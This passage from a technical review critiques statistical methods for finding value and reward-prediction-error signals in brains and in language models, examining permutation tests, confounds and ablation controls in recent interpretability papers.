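For existing recordings, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a permutation test. They compared a neuron's t-value for the action values of its own session with its t-values for action values from other sessions. The other sessions' action values also drift, so the comparison shows how large a t-value can get from drift alone. The test identified 29% of the simulated action-value neurons and flagged no more random walks than expected by chance.

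They applied it to 214 neurons from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rats. The standard method had classed 32% of these as action-value neurons at a strict threshold. In the corrected test, 3.6% passed, where about 2% would pass by chance. They did not conclude that the striatum lacks action values, and they had no access to the recordings from its dorsal part, where other laboratories had reported more such neurons. They also made no claim about reward prediction errors.

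Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, answered with recordings from 27 rats in a maze and three monkeys. They applied four tests to the rat data:

- Session permutation is the test that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had used.
- The pseudosession test compares the real session with simulated sessions from a learning model fitted to the same animal.
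- Two versions of phase randomisation split a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave by a random amount and add them up again. This keeps much of the drift but scrambles its timing.

The pseudosession and phase tests found more action-value neurons than chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and parts of the striatum.

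Shin and colleagues think session permutation is too strict for their experiment. The better side of the maze switched at every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the value series from different sessions resembled each other or were mirror images. A real value neuron would therefore also correlate with the values from other sessions. They prefer phase randomisation, which gave the expected false-positive rate of about 5% on their simulated neurons.

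That check is weaker than it sounds. Each simulated neuron kept 0.8 of its underlying activity from one trial to the next, so only about 1% remained after 20 trials, or half a block. The simulation therefore contained little of the slow drift that causes false positives. Harris found that phase randomisation produced many of them when the drift was slower. The neurons that passed session permutation are better evidence, because making a test too strict causes it to miss real signals, not to produce false ones.

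The reply is less decisive about policy. Depending on the area, 26 to 63% of the rats' action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, 13 to 43% followed the difference, and 0 to 23% followed an action value alone. The monkeys' neurons showed a similar mixture, and drift is unlikely to explain the monkey results because the experimenters shuffled the options from trial to trial.

Both groups accept that the ordinary t-test finds too many value neurons and that a valid test must allow for drift. More recently, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used pseudosessions to do this, and *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* compared each neuron with 200 of them. Several areas still seem to show value-related activity under these stricter tests, but it is unclear how much of it represents the values of individual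 actions.

### Borrowing values from other runs

A language model's activity also changes slowly. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sparse-autoencoder features persist longer in ordinary text than in shuffled text. The chance that a half-written solution will succeed also changes gradually. Fifty solutions of 1,000 tokens each therefore provide 50,000 data points, but perhaps not many more than 50 independent ones.

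Session permutation carries over directly if each solution counts as a session. The researcher measures how well the activity in each run matches the value series from that run and adds up the results. The null distribution comes from doing the same after shuffling the value series between runs, refitting any probe each time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula for the p-value:

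p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The method also requires runs of the same length. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses it with 1,000 shuffles, and therefore cuts every session to the length of the shortest. For language models, shuffling among solutions of similar length would waste less data.

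A signal can still match value because the two share a cause. An easy problem may have both high value and distinctive wording, and shuffling between problems would make the wording look like a value signal. To avoid this, a researcher can have the model attempt each problem many times and shuffle only among attempts at the same problem. The wording is then the same in every shuffle, so the signal must distinguish attempts that are going well from those going badly.

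If there is only one long run, *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a fallback test, which slides one series along the other and checks whether the true alignment fits best. One of the series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. Lubana and colleagues found that language-model activations are not stationary, so the value series would have to be.

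### Setting the values at random

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by controlling the rewards. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recommends randomising every stimulus, interval and reward. Researchers can then redraw the rewards by the same rule, perhaps a thousand times, and see how often the redrawn values match the activity as well as the real ones did.

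The four conditions in the table above are a good starting point for testing a trained network. On each trial, the researcher draws one of the four pairs of payoffs at random, and the network chooses between the two options. Activity that follows only the difference between the two payoffs could come from a policy, whereas activity that also follows their sum carries information about reward that the choice alone doesn't require.

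Stating the payoffs in a language model's prompt creates another confound, because a feature may respond to large numbers rather than to value. It would be better to use arbitrary symbols whose payoffs the model has to learn from earlier trials, to reassign the payoffs among the symbols in each run, and to analyze trials from after the model has learned the payoffs.

### The best of 128,000 candidates

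In a model with 32 layers of 4,000 activations each, a researcher can test 128,000 activations for a value signal. Even if none carried one, about 6,400 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The Dead Salmons paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" spots because they had not corrected for the number of tests.

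The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000004. Reaching that with shuffled data would take more than two million shuffles. Another method needs only a thousand. It repeats the whole search on each shuffled dataset and keeps the best score. The best score on the real data then has to beat most of the best scores from the shuffled data. The repeated search must include every choice the researcher made, such as the layer and the token position. The same applies when searching sparse-autoencoder features for TD errors.

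Even a top-scoring feature that passes this test will look stronger than it is. With 100 independent problems and 128,000 unrelated activations, the best correlation would usually exceed 0.4 by chance. *What Are "Voodoo Correlations"?* describes how researchers got correlations of 0.85 or 0.90 between brain activity and personality by selecting brain regions and measuring the correlation on the same data. The remedy is to pick the feature on one set of problems and report its score on another.

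The split should keep all attempts at a problem in the same set. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) checked whether this mattered for probes trained to predict how a model would react to a disturbance in its reasoning. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so little information had leaked between the sets in that case. But the check takes almost no effort, and Harris's results show how badly a random split can mislead.

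Researchers can also test whether training produced the signal by running the same probe on copies of the model with random weights. The Dead Salmons paper trained probes to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words in a review indicate whether it is favourable, and enough of that information survived the random layers for the probes to use. A value probe that does no better on the trained model than on random copies may likewise be picking up the wording of the problem. That result wouldn't prove that the trained model ignores the information.

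Claims about single units, such as the "value neurons" of Xu and Yuksekgonul, also need a comparison with a random rotation of the layer's activations. The rotation mixes the neurons together but preserves everything an ordinary linear probe can read. If the best mixture predicts value as well as the best real neuron, the layer contains the information, but individual neurons have no special role in carrying it.

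### Length, position and difficulty

Some confounds are specific to text. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that linear probes on a model's activations can predict how many tokens remain in its answer. If the chance of success rises as a solution nears its end, a signal that only tracks the remaining tokens would look like a value signal. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that, across five models, a confidence-type score had correlations of 0.20 to 0.37 with accuracy and −0.23 to −0.42 with length. In four of the five models, the score was more closely related to length than to accuracy.

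Partial correlation measures what is left after accounting for a third quantity. Suppose a feature correlates 0.5 with value, and both correlate −0.7 with length. The partial correlation is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02

so length explains nearly all of the apparent relationship. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives a real example, in which probes had to predict how many separate statements a sentence contains. Simply counting tokens gave a correlation of 0.81, better than two of the three probes. After controlling for length, the token count had no predictive power, while the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The paper also compared sentences of exactly equal length, which is safer because it doesn't assume a straight-line relationship. In a search for value, a researcher could compare tokens at the same position in solutions of the same length.

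Difficulty is harder to deal with because it partly determines value. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that linear probes can read a problem's difficulty from a model's activations. A hard problem is less likely to be solved, so a feature that no longer correlates with value once difficulty is controlled for might still be a value estimate made once, at the start, but it couldn't be one that is updated as the solution progresses.

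*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows how problem difficulty can also distort results over time. A probe for eventual success was already 76% accurate after four tokens of reasoning. Its average accuracy then fell as the reasoning got longer, because easy problems finished early and left a growing share of hard ones, on which the probe had been less accurate from the start. The fall could be mistaken for the model losing confidence, but within each level of difficulty the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

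## Do language models contain units for value and prediction error?

The search for prediction errors in language models largely began with *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, play a small game through its prompt. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could improve only by using the earlier moves and rewards in the text, which is called in-context learning.

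In each episode, the model chose Left or Right and arrived in an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, with no reward. It then chose Left or Right again and received a reward. The same choices always led to the same result. The researchers did 100 runs of 30 episodes each, and picked the moves at random in the first seven episodes of each run so that the text would vary. Llama often found the best path, but a smaller version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

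### Three explanations of the choices

Demircan and colleagues fitted three behavioural models to Llama's choices. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to those choices, with the sign reversed. Lower scores mean a better fit.

| Behavioural model | What determines the choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward expected over both steps, learned from TD errors | 2,729 |
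| Myopic learning | Reward expected from the next step only | 2,864 |
| Repetition | How often the same choice came up before in that state | 5,745 |

The first step never gives a reward, so the myopic model predicts no preference between Left and Right there. Q-learning's lead of 135 is strong evidence that Llama's first choice depended on the later reward.

It is much weaker evidence for TD learning. If the fits covered Llama's own 4,600 choices, a coin toss would score about 3,190, and Q-learning gave the actual choice a typical probability of only about 0.55. Another model might therefore explain the choices much better. The repetition model was also easy to beat, since it did worse than a coin toss. A repetition model with an adjustable strength could have matched the coin toss by setting the strength to zero.

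The comparison left out several more plausible alternatives that would also let a later reward influence the first choice. Llama has the whole history in its prompt, so it could look up the best episode so far and copy its moves. It could also average the final reward over episodes that began with Left, which needs no TD error. Or it could learn a policy directly, like Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated learner.

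They differ from Q-learning in how fast that happens. Suppose the path Left, Right pays 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting:

| Learner | Value of Left at the start, after one episode | After two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 0.25 |
| Running average of final rewards | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Copying the best episode | Chooses Left at once | Chooses Left |

One-step Q-learning needs a second visit because the reward first has to raise the value of the middle state. The seven random episodes blur this difference because they usually include several rewarded paths before Llama makes its first choice. The original two-step task (Daw et al., 2011) used occasional surprising transitions to separate planning from TD learning. The transitions in Llama's version are fully predictable, so it can't separate the two this way.

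### A feature that resembles the error

Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each of Llama's 80 layers, using 18,000 recordings from the game. Some came from versions in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway through, which produces large prediction errors. They compared every feature with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The best match was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58.

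A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the error share about a third of their variance. It is also the highest of many correlations, so it overstates the relationship, as the previous section explained. In the examples the researchers plotted, though, the feature jumped when the game changed, as expected if it tracks prediction error rather than a steady preference for one path.

Negative errors pose a further difficulty. These autoencoders replace negative feature values with zero, so a feature can't fall below zero, much like a neuron's firing rate. A single feature for both kinds of error could signal a worse-than-expected outcome only by dropping from a resting level above zero, which the training penalty on activity discourages. Two features, one for better-than-expected outcomes and one for worse, would be a more natural arrangement.

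The researchers then set the feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned less, and Q-learning fit its choices less well. These two results are not independent, because anything that makes choices more random will lower both earnings and fit.

For comparison, they zeroed the feature in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with the TD error. This did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. In both cases they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, so the replacement alone can't explain the difference. But the least correlated feature may hardly be active during the game, in which case zeroing it would change little. A better control would be a feature that is as active as the TD error feature but tracks something else that matters in the game, such as the reward or the current state. Zeroing a feature that tracks only the reward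 could do the same damage, because the model can't learn from rewards it can't detect.

In another test, they set the feature to −10, after which later features correlated less with both values and TD errors. The autoencoder never produces a negative value, so this pushed the activations outside their usual range.

### Errors without a reward

Demircan and colleagues also gave Llama records of other learners. They trained 50 Q-learning agents to cross a five-by-five grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and -1 for every other step, and had Llama predict each agent's next move. It predicted better when the record contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Because a Q-learning program had produced the moves, the researchers knew which errors to look for. Four features in layer 40 or later correlated at 0.75 or more with the agent's TD error. Zeroing them made the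 predictions clearly worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same layers made little difference.

This is better evidence that Llama represents something close to a TD error, but the error is that of the agent in the text. A model can better predict a learner's behaviour by tracking what the learner expects, whether or not the model itself expects or receives any reward.

In a third task, which had no reward, Llama read 401 steps of a random walk around a network of 15 places in three clusters. After about 100 steps, it predicted a permitted next place almost perfectly. Its features correlated strongly with the successor representation, a table of how often each place is likely to come up in the future, with later visits counting less. TD learning can build this table by treating visits to places as rewards.

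These features may therefore belong to a general system for predicting sequences, much as Costa and colleagues found that dopamine responds to errors about neutral cues. The simplest signal of this kind would be surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was. Surprise and reward prediction error diverge when good outcomes become common. If reward has a 10% chance, receiving it is surprising and gives an error of +0.9. If reward has a 90% chance, missing it is just as surprising but gives an error of −0.9, so a feature that rises in both cases codes surprise.

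### How a coordinate becomes a value neuron

Xu and Yuksekgonul looked for individual neurons rather than directions. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the list of activations that each layer passes to the next. Most of their experiments use language models solving maths problems, where a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With almost no discounting, value is the chance of reaching the right answer.

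They trained a probe to estimate value from the activations of one layer by minimising the TD error between successive estimates. The probe is a small two-layer network with 1,024 internal units, so it can combine activations in ways that a linear probe cannot. They then ranked the neurons by the total size of their weights in the probe's first layer, removed the lowest-ranked ones and checked how well the rest predicted success. Predictions stayed about as good with up to 99% of the neurons removed. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

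This shows that a few neurons are enough for the probe, but the other neurons may carry the same information, because a layer can represent a fact in many places. Training a new probe on a random 1% of the neurons would directly test whether the information is concentrated.

The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a randomly chosen problem the model solves gets a higher score than one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. Using only activations from before the model began its answer, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length.

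| Predictor of success | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole layer | 0.60 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The comparison also favored the value neurons, because their scores come from whichever pruning level worked best. MATH500 is a standard set of 500 competition problems. If a fifth of them serve as the test set, an AUC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the gap between the two predictors.

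The value neurons therefore probably carry only a little more information than question length does. Before the model writes anything, value depends mostly on how hard the problem is for it. The AUC rose above 0.8 at the end of the answer, which is unsurprising because the activations then contain information about the whole solution.

### Zeroing 1% of a layer

Xu and Yuksekgonul ran an ablation test on a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on maths. The unaltered model solved 75.2% of MATH500. They then zeroed 1% of the neurons in a single layer, about 36 out of 3,584, and tested it again. An earlier version of the paper also reports results for neurons chosen with a probe trained only on the final reward.

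| Layer | Value neurons from the TD-trained probe | Neurons from the final-reward probe | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 66.4% | 74.6% |

These neurons clearly matter to the model, but the middle column is a reason to doubt that they matter because they carry value. Both probes were supposed to predict the chance of a correct answer. If the model kept its value estimate in a few neurons and relied on it, both probes should have found many of those neurons, and removing either set should have done similar damage. The earlier version concluded that the neurons from TD training are more critical to reasoning, but TD training also rewards a probe for giving similar estimates from one token to the next, which may favour neurons with large, steady activity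 for reasons unrelated to value.

A random set of neurons is a poor control if the 36 value neurons are much more active than the rest, because zeroing the random set disturbs the layer far less. If the value neurons are typically ten times as active, zeroing them removes about half of the layer's total squared activity, whereas zeroing 36 ordinary neurons removes 1%.

The latest version, from November 2026, deals with part of this objection. In layer 2, Xu and Yuksekgonul also removed four kinds of component that other researchers had found to be unusually large or influential. Removing the "massive activations", a few neurons with extreme values, raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Removing the "rogue dimensions" did the most harm of the four, lowering accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. These outliers therefore don't explain the effect. A set of neurons matched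 to the value neurons in typical size would be a more direct control.

Removing the value neurons largely spared factual recall, which counts against the idea that the removal simply broke the model. But a factual answer takes only a few tokens, while a maths solution takes hundreds. If the damage added a 0.5% risk at each token of an error that ruins the answer, 98% of five-token answers would avoid such an error, but only 22% of 300-token solutions would. A better comparison would be a long task that doesn't depend on expected success, such as copying out a passage with small changes.

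Xu and Yuksekgonul also found that the value neurons exist before reinforcement learning. With 99% of neurons removed, about 44% of those remaining in the base model were also among those remaining in the maths-trained version. This is an overlap score of 0.283, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. The result fits the idea that predicting text already produces something like a value estimate. However, unusually large activations can also stay in the same places through later training, so the overlap doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

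### Finding the dopamine neurons

A dopamine neuron, in Xu and Yuksekgonul's sense, tracks the TD error as the solution unfolds. The earlier version of the paper found them by looking at surprises. It took solutions that succeeded although the value probe had expected failure, and solutions that failed although the probe had expected success. For each neuron, the researchers smoothed its activity over time and calculated

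score = typical peak in surprising successes − typical trough in surprising failures

A neuron can get a high score without behaving differently in the two groups. A neuron that swings between +1.5 and −1.5 in every solution scores 3, and so does one that rises to +1.5 only after good surprises and falls to −1.5 only after bad ones. The extra condition that peaks be positive and troughs negative excludes very few neurons, because the researchers had centred each neuron's activity on zero. The score would have been more informative if it had compared peaks with peaks and troughs with troughs between the two groups.

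Their best example, neuron 1517 in layer 5, is more persuasive than the score. In one successful solution, the model began with a low estimated value and derived a key result at around the 200th token. The neuron's activity spiked at that point and then fell back. In a failed solution that had started well, its activity dipped between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model made a mistake. The fall after the spike is informative because a value signal should have stayed high after the key result. The fall in dopamine when Kim and colleagues froze the virtual corridor was informative in the same way. But these are selected examples, and a neuron that marks the moment of stating a conclusion would show the same spike and fall in the successful solution.

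The latest version also uses a probe here. It averages the activations within each paragraph of a solution and trains the probe to predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.281.

### Value or a change in value?

A unit can correlate with the change in value without representing change at all. Suppose value has the same variance, σ², at each step, and successive values have a correlation of ρ. Write the change as Δ = V(now) − V(before). For a unit that codes only the present value,

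covariance of V(now) and Δ = σ² − ρσ² = (1 − ρ)σ²

variance of Δ = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

correlation = (1 − ρ)σ² / (σ × σ√(2(1 − ρ))) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Even a unit that tracks value perfectly resembles a prediction-error unit, because upward jumps in value tend to end at high values. The correlation between value and its change from the previous step is 0.71 when successive values are uncorrelated, and falls to 0.32 when the correlation between successive values (ρ) is 0.8.

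The remedy is to enter the two values separately in a regression:

activity = a + b × V(now) + c × V(before) + noise

| What the unit codes | b | c | Correlation with the change, if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Present value minus half the previous value | 1 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Change in value | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The sign of c distinguishes an error unit from a value unit. An error unit must respond less when the model already expected to succeed, whereas a value unit's response doesn't depend on the earlier expectation. Caplin and Dean's test similarly required the dopamine response to rise with the prize and fall with the value of the lottery.

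The test also tolerates noisy measurements. Researchers can estimate the value at a point in a solution by having the model finish the solution many times from there and counting successes. With about a dozen attempts, the noise might have a quarter of the variance of the true values. For ρ = 0.8, the regression would then give b = 0.66 and c = 0.22 for a pure value unit, because the previous value helps correct for errors in measuring the present one. An error unit would get b = 0.44 and c = −0.44. The noise changes the coefficients, but the sign of c still distinguishes the two units. The main drawback is that the test needs more data, because the correlation between the two values makes the variance of each coefficient about 2.8 times as large.

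Xu and Yuksekgonul trained their probe to predict the difference directly instead of running this regression. The probe can do so partly by reading the present value, and two steps in their procedure make this easier.

The first is that they used only changes larger than 0.3, after finding that this threshold gave the highest correlation of the four they tried. But large changes predict the resulting value better than small ones do. If value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, a pure value unit's correlation with the change is 0.32 across all the data and about 0.61 when only changes above 0.3 are included.

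They also subtracted each neuron's average over the whole solution. This removes stable differences between easy and hard problems, so successive values become less alike and the formula gives a higher correlation. For example, if 60% of the variance in value is between problems, removing it lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.5, even without the threshold. The average also includes tokens from later paragraphs, so the adjusted activity at an early step contains some information about later steps.

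A noisy value unit could easily produce the published correlation of 0.281, but that correlation doesn't rule out an error unit.

### Picking the best next paragraph

Xu and Yuksekgonul also used the dopamine probe to select the model's output as it wrote. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four continuations, and they kept the one with the highest predicted error. On the held-out part of MATH500, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 77.8%. Choosing at random among the four left it at 72.2%, and a rival method that compared the trained model with its base version reached 75.0%. Without retraining, the same probe raised accuracy on the easier problems of another benchmark from 90.7% to 94.4%.

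These are useful gains, although 5.6 points on a fifth of MATH500 would amount to only about six problems. They don't help to decide what the probe reads. All four continuations start from the same point, so V(now) in the TD error is the same for each. Before the final answer there is no reward, and the error becomes

δ = γV(next) − the same number for every candidate

The continuation with the largest error therefore always has the highest value, so a perfect value probe and a perfect error probe would select the same continuations.

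In another experiment, on a 14-billion-weight model, the researchers zeroed the 20% of neurons in earlier layers that the value probe weighted most heavily, and neuron 1517 lost its usual peaks and dips in activity. Zeroing a random 20% had little effect. They conclude that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. But zeroing only 1% of the neurons in a single layer, chosen using the value probe, ruined the smaller model's maths, so after a loss of 20%, any neuron that depends on how the solution is going would probably behave abnormally.

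### What the latest version concedes

In the abstract, Xu and Yuksekgonul still call the ablation results causal evidence that value neurons encode information about reward, and say that dopamine neurons encode TD errors. They are more careful later in the paper, where they say that the names are an analogy based on computational role, and that their neurons are coordinates picked out by supervised probes, not biologically characterised cell types. They call the ablation experiments preliminary and list two possible confounds, large activation magnitudes and "probe stability across rollouts". The second means that a probe trained on a fresh set of solutions might pick out different neurons, which is close to the problem with the two probes in the ablation table.

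They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication, which she pre-registered, meaning she fixed the plan before seeing the results. They say it improved their understanding of the findings but don't report its results. Such a replication is more useful than another benchmark by the same team because the original result depends on so many choices of layer, threshold and pruning level.

Other researchers have questioned the vocabulary. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) groups Xu and Yuksekgonul's work with other papers that name directions in language models after emotion, pain or dopamine, and points out that such names can affect whether people think a model deserves moral consideration. Its experiment tests a direction that separates good from bad outcomes in a maze. If the direction reads out the outcome, two runs that end in the same known outcome should give the same reading,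 however they got there. The readings differed. A similar design would test the coefficient c directly for dopamine neurons. Researchers could find solutions that reach equally promising positions, some after a setback and some after a breakthrough, and see whether the neurons respond differently.

### A probe that trains the model

Probes can be useful enough to replace a critic altogether. When developers train a language model on problems with checkable answers, they usually subtract a baseline, b, from the reward:

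advantage = reward − b

A positive advantage (reward minus a baseline) makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The best simple baseline is close to the problem's value, meaning the model's average reward on it, so solving a hard problem produces a larger advantage than solving an easy one. One common method, PPO, trains a separate critic to estimate this value, which roughly doubles the compute. Another, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and uses the average reward as the baseline, which leaves room for fewer different problems in each round.

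*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gets the baseline from the model's own activations. Its method, POISE, gives a linear probe the activations from the end of the problem and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. The model attempts each problem twice, and the probe uses the activations from one attempt to set the baseline for the other, because a baseline that depends on the attempt it is used to judge can push training in the wrong direction.

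In tests on four models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights, the probe often predicted success better than a separately trained critic the same size as the model. Choi and colleagues then used the probe to train two smaller models on maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. With the same computing budget, the models did better than with DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, and the updates were less noisy. So a linear probe can extract from a model's activations an estimate of expected reward that is good enough to train on.

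Training would work with almost any baseline, however. Suppose a model solves a problem three times out of four. With b at 0.75, a success has an advantage of +0.25 and a failure −0.75. With b at 0.2, they are +0.8 and −0.2. The average update is the same in both cases, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the effects of b cancel out. A better baseline only reduces the noise. If a suitably scaled baseline has a correlation of r with the reward, the advantage has 1 − r² times the reward's variance, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance. Question length could also serve as a baseline, though a weaker one.

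POISE has a value signal during training, in the same sense as any actor–critic system, because its update rule uses the probe's output as value. The language model never receives that output. The model's later layers may use the same activations to evaluate the solution's progress, or only to represent that the problem is long, is unfamiliar or contains many fractions. The probe would be equally useful for training either way.

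## Is the signal value, confidence, preference or general positivity?

In the maths problems that Xu and Yuksekgonul used, several quantities rise and fall together. When a solution is going well, its value is high, the model is confident in it, and the model prefers continuing to starting again. The text also contains more words such as "correct" and "works". A signal for confidence, preference or positive wording would therefore look like a value signal.

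In other tasks, value, confidence, preference and general positivity differ. Suppose a language model can either write a letter of condolence or attempt a hard proof. It writes such letters well, so its confidence in the letter is high, but it usually chooses proofs, so its preference for the letter is low. The letter's general positivity, meaning how pleasant the content is, whoever it concerns, is also low because the subject is sad. If the reward for the letter rises from one point to ten, the letter's value rises tenfold, but the model is no more likely to write it well and the subject is just as sad.

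Five papers from 2026 report directions in language models that might represent value, confidence, preference or general positivity. The researchers built these directions from different material, mostly in different models, and gave them different names.

### The value axis

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis from 300 guessing games in which another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the part of Qwen3-8B, so that they could decide when the player discovered the hidden rule. In games with 25 new rules, tokens after the player satisfied the rule scored higher than tokens before it more than 95% of the time. But a direction that tracked position would also do well on this test, because the later tokens are nearer the end of the paragraph.

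The maths tests are more informative. After Qwen had answered 455 questions from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the researchers asked it whether its answer was correct. Scores on the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no", and the pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. When they steered Qwen by adding the axis during unfinished solutions, it said "yes" more often when asked if it would succeed and less often when the question was inverted. A direction that merely made the model agreeable would have produced more "yes" answers to both questions.

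The code tests fit the confidence explanation less well. Jiang and colleagues took 225 correct programs and altered each in several ways. The axis separated the originals best from versions with shuffled lines (by 1.05 standard deviations) and next best from versions with every variable renamed to a single letter (0.69). It separated them less well from versions with real bugs. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so a signal for expected success should respond more to bugs than to renaming. The axis may partly track how closely a text resembles what the model would have written itself. That would also explain why the axis score rose on new questions from a benchmark after the researchers trained Qwen on that benchmark's answers.

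They then changed the model's preferences by training 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. Training raised the rate at which the copies chose their word from 27% to 88%, but the share of trials in which that word scored highest on the axis rose only from 21% to 36.2%. So after training, in at least about half the trials, a copy must have chosen its word even though another word scored higher on the axis.

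In a footnote and an appendix, Jiang and colleagues report that the rise appeared only when the word was in the model's own answer. In ten of the trained copies, the axis scored the word highest in 24.1% of trials before training and 35.9% after. When they read the axis at the same word in the user's list, the figures were 19.3% and 20.2%. They also steered the word in the user's list in the untrained model, and pushing its score up did not make the model choose it more often. The model chose it about 38% of the time with no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction.

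An agent that chooses by value has to rate its options before picking one, as TD-Gammon rated positions before moving. The value axis doesn't seem to do this here. It tracks how well the model's answer is going once the model has begun it, so Jiang and colleagues interpret it as confidence rather than the desirability of the word. Still, the model might compare the options at a later token, such as the last one before its answer, and steering the words in the list would not affect an estimate formed there.

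The same appendix describes a second direction, which Jiang and colleagues call the boundary axis, that does affect choice. It is computed from the same games by comparing the paragraph written just after the first successful guess and its +1 with the paragraph that contained the guess. After preference training, the chosen word scored higher on this axis in the user's list as well as in the answer. Steering a word in the list along the axis raised its chance of being chosen from 37.7% to 44.1%.

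This is the clearest separation of confidence from preference so far, because both directions come from one model and one set of conversations. The gain is 6.4 percentage points, averaged over ten words. However, this is only half of a full separation, which would also require showing that the boundary axis does not change backtracking or stated confidence.

These results don't separate either axis from value in the strict sense, because every success in the games earned the same +1. Jiang and colleagues define value as the likelihood that the current strategy will succeed, which is confidence.

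### The preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly showed Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, two tasks and let it choose which to do. From these choices they gave each of 6,000 tasks a utility, a number set so that the model tends to choose the task with the higher utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt, and the probe's weights are the preference vector.

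The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities on new tasks, and 0.834 when the researchers held out a whole topic, such as coding. A probe could do this by recognising the kind of task, so they trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises what a passage is about. The second probe did worse, and the gap was wider on new topics.

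Gilg and colleagues ran a sharper test by changing the persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, wrote a compliant reply to each, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The harmful versions normally scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but they scored 1.15 higher when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. On the same conversations, the text encoder's probe scored the harmful versions 3.23 lower normally and 1.01 lower with the evil character. The requests and replies stayed the same, so a fixed rating of how positive the content is cannot explain the reversal in Gemma's probe.

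The reversal happened only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's request, and in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B at both points, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse. The vector also predicts the evil character's own choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.243. The normal model's utilities do worse, with a correlation of −0.146 with the evil character's utilities.

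Steering with this vector had a much larger effect than steering along the value or boundary axis. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task in each pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Raising the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation size raised the chance that Gemma chose the task it was added to from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect. An earlier post on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had called the steering effect "weak but statistically significant". The later result depends on choosing the layer well, which the researchers did on a small set of pairs before measuring the effect on a larger set. None of the methods they tried produced a comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B.

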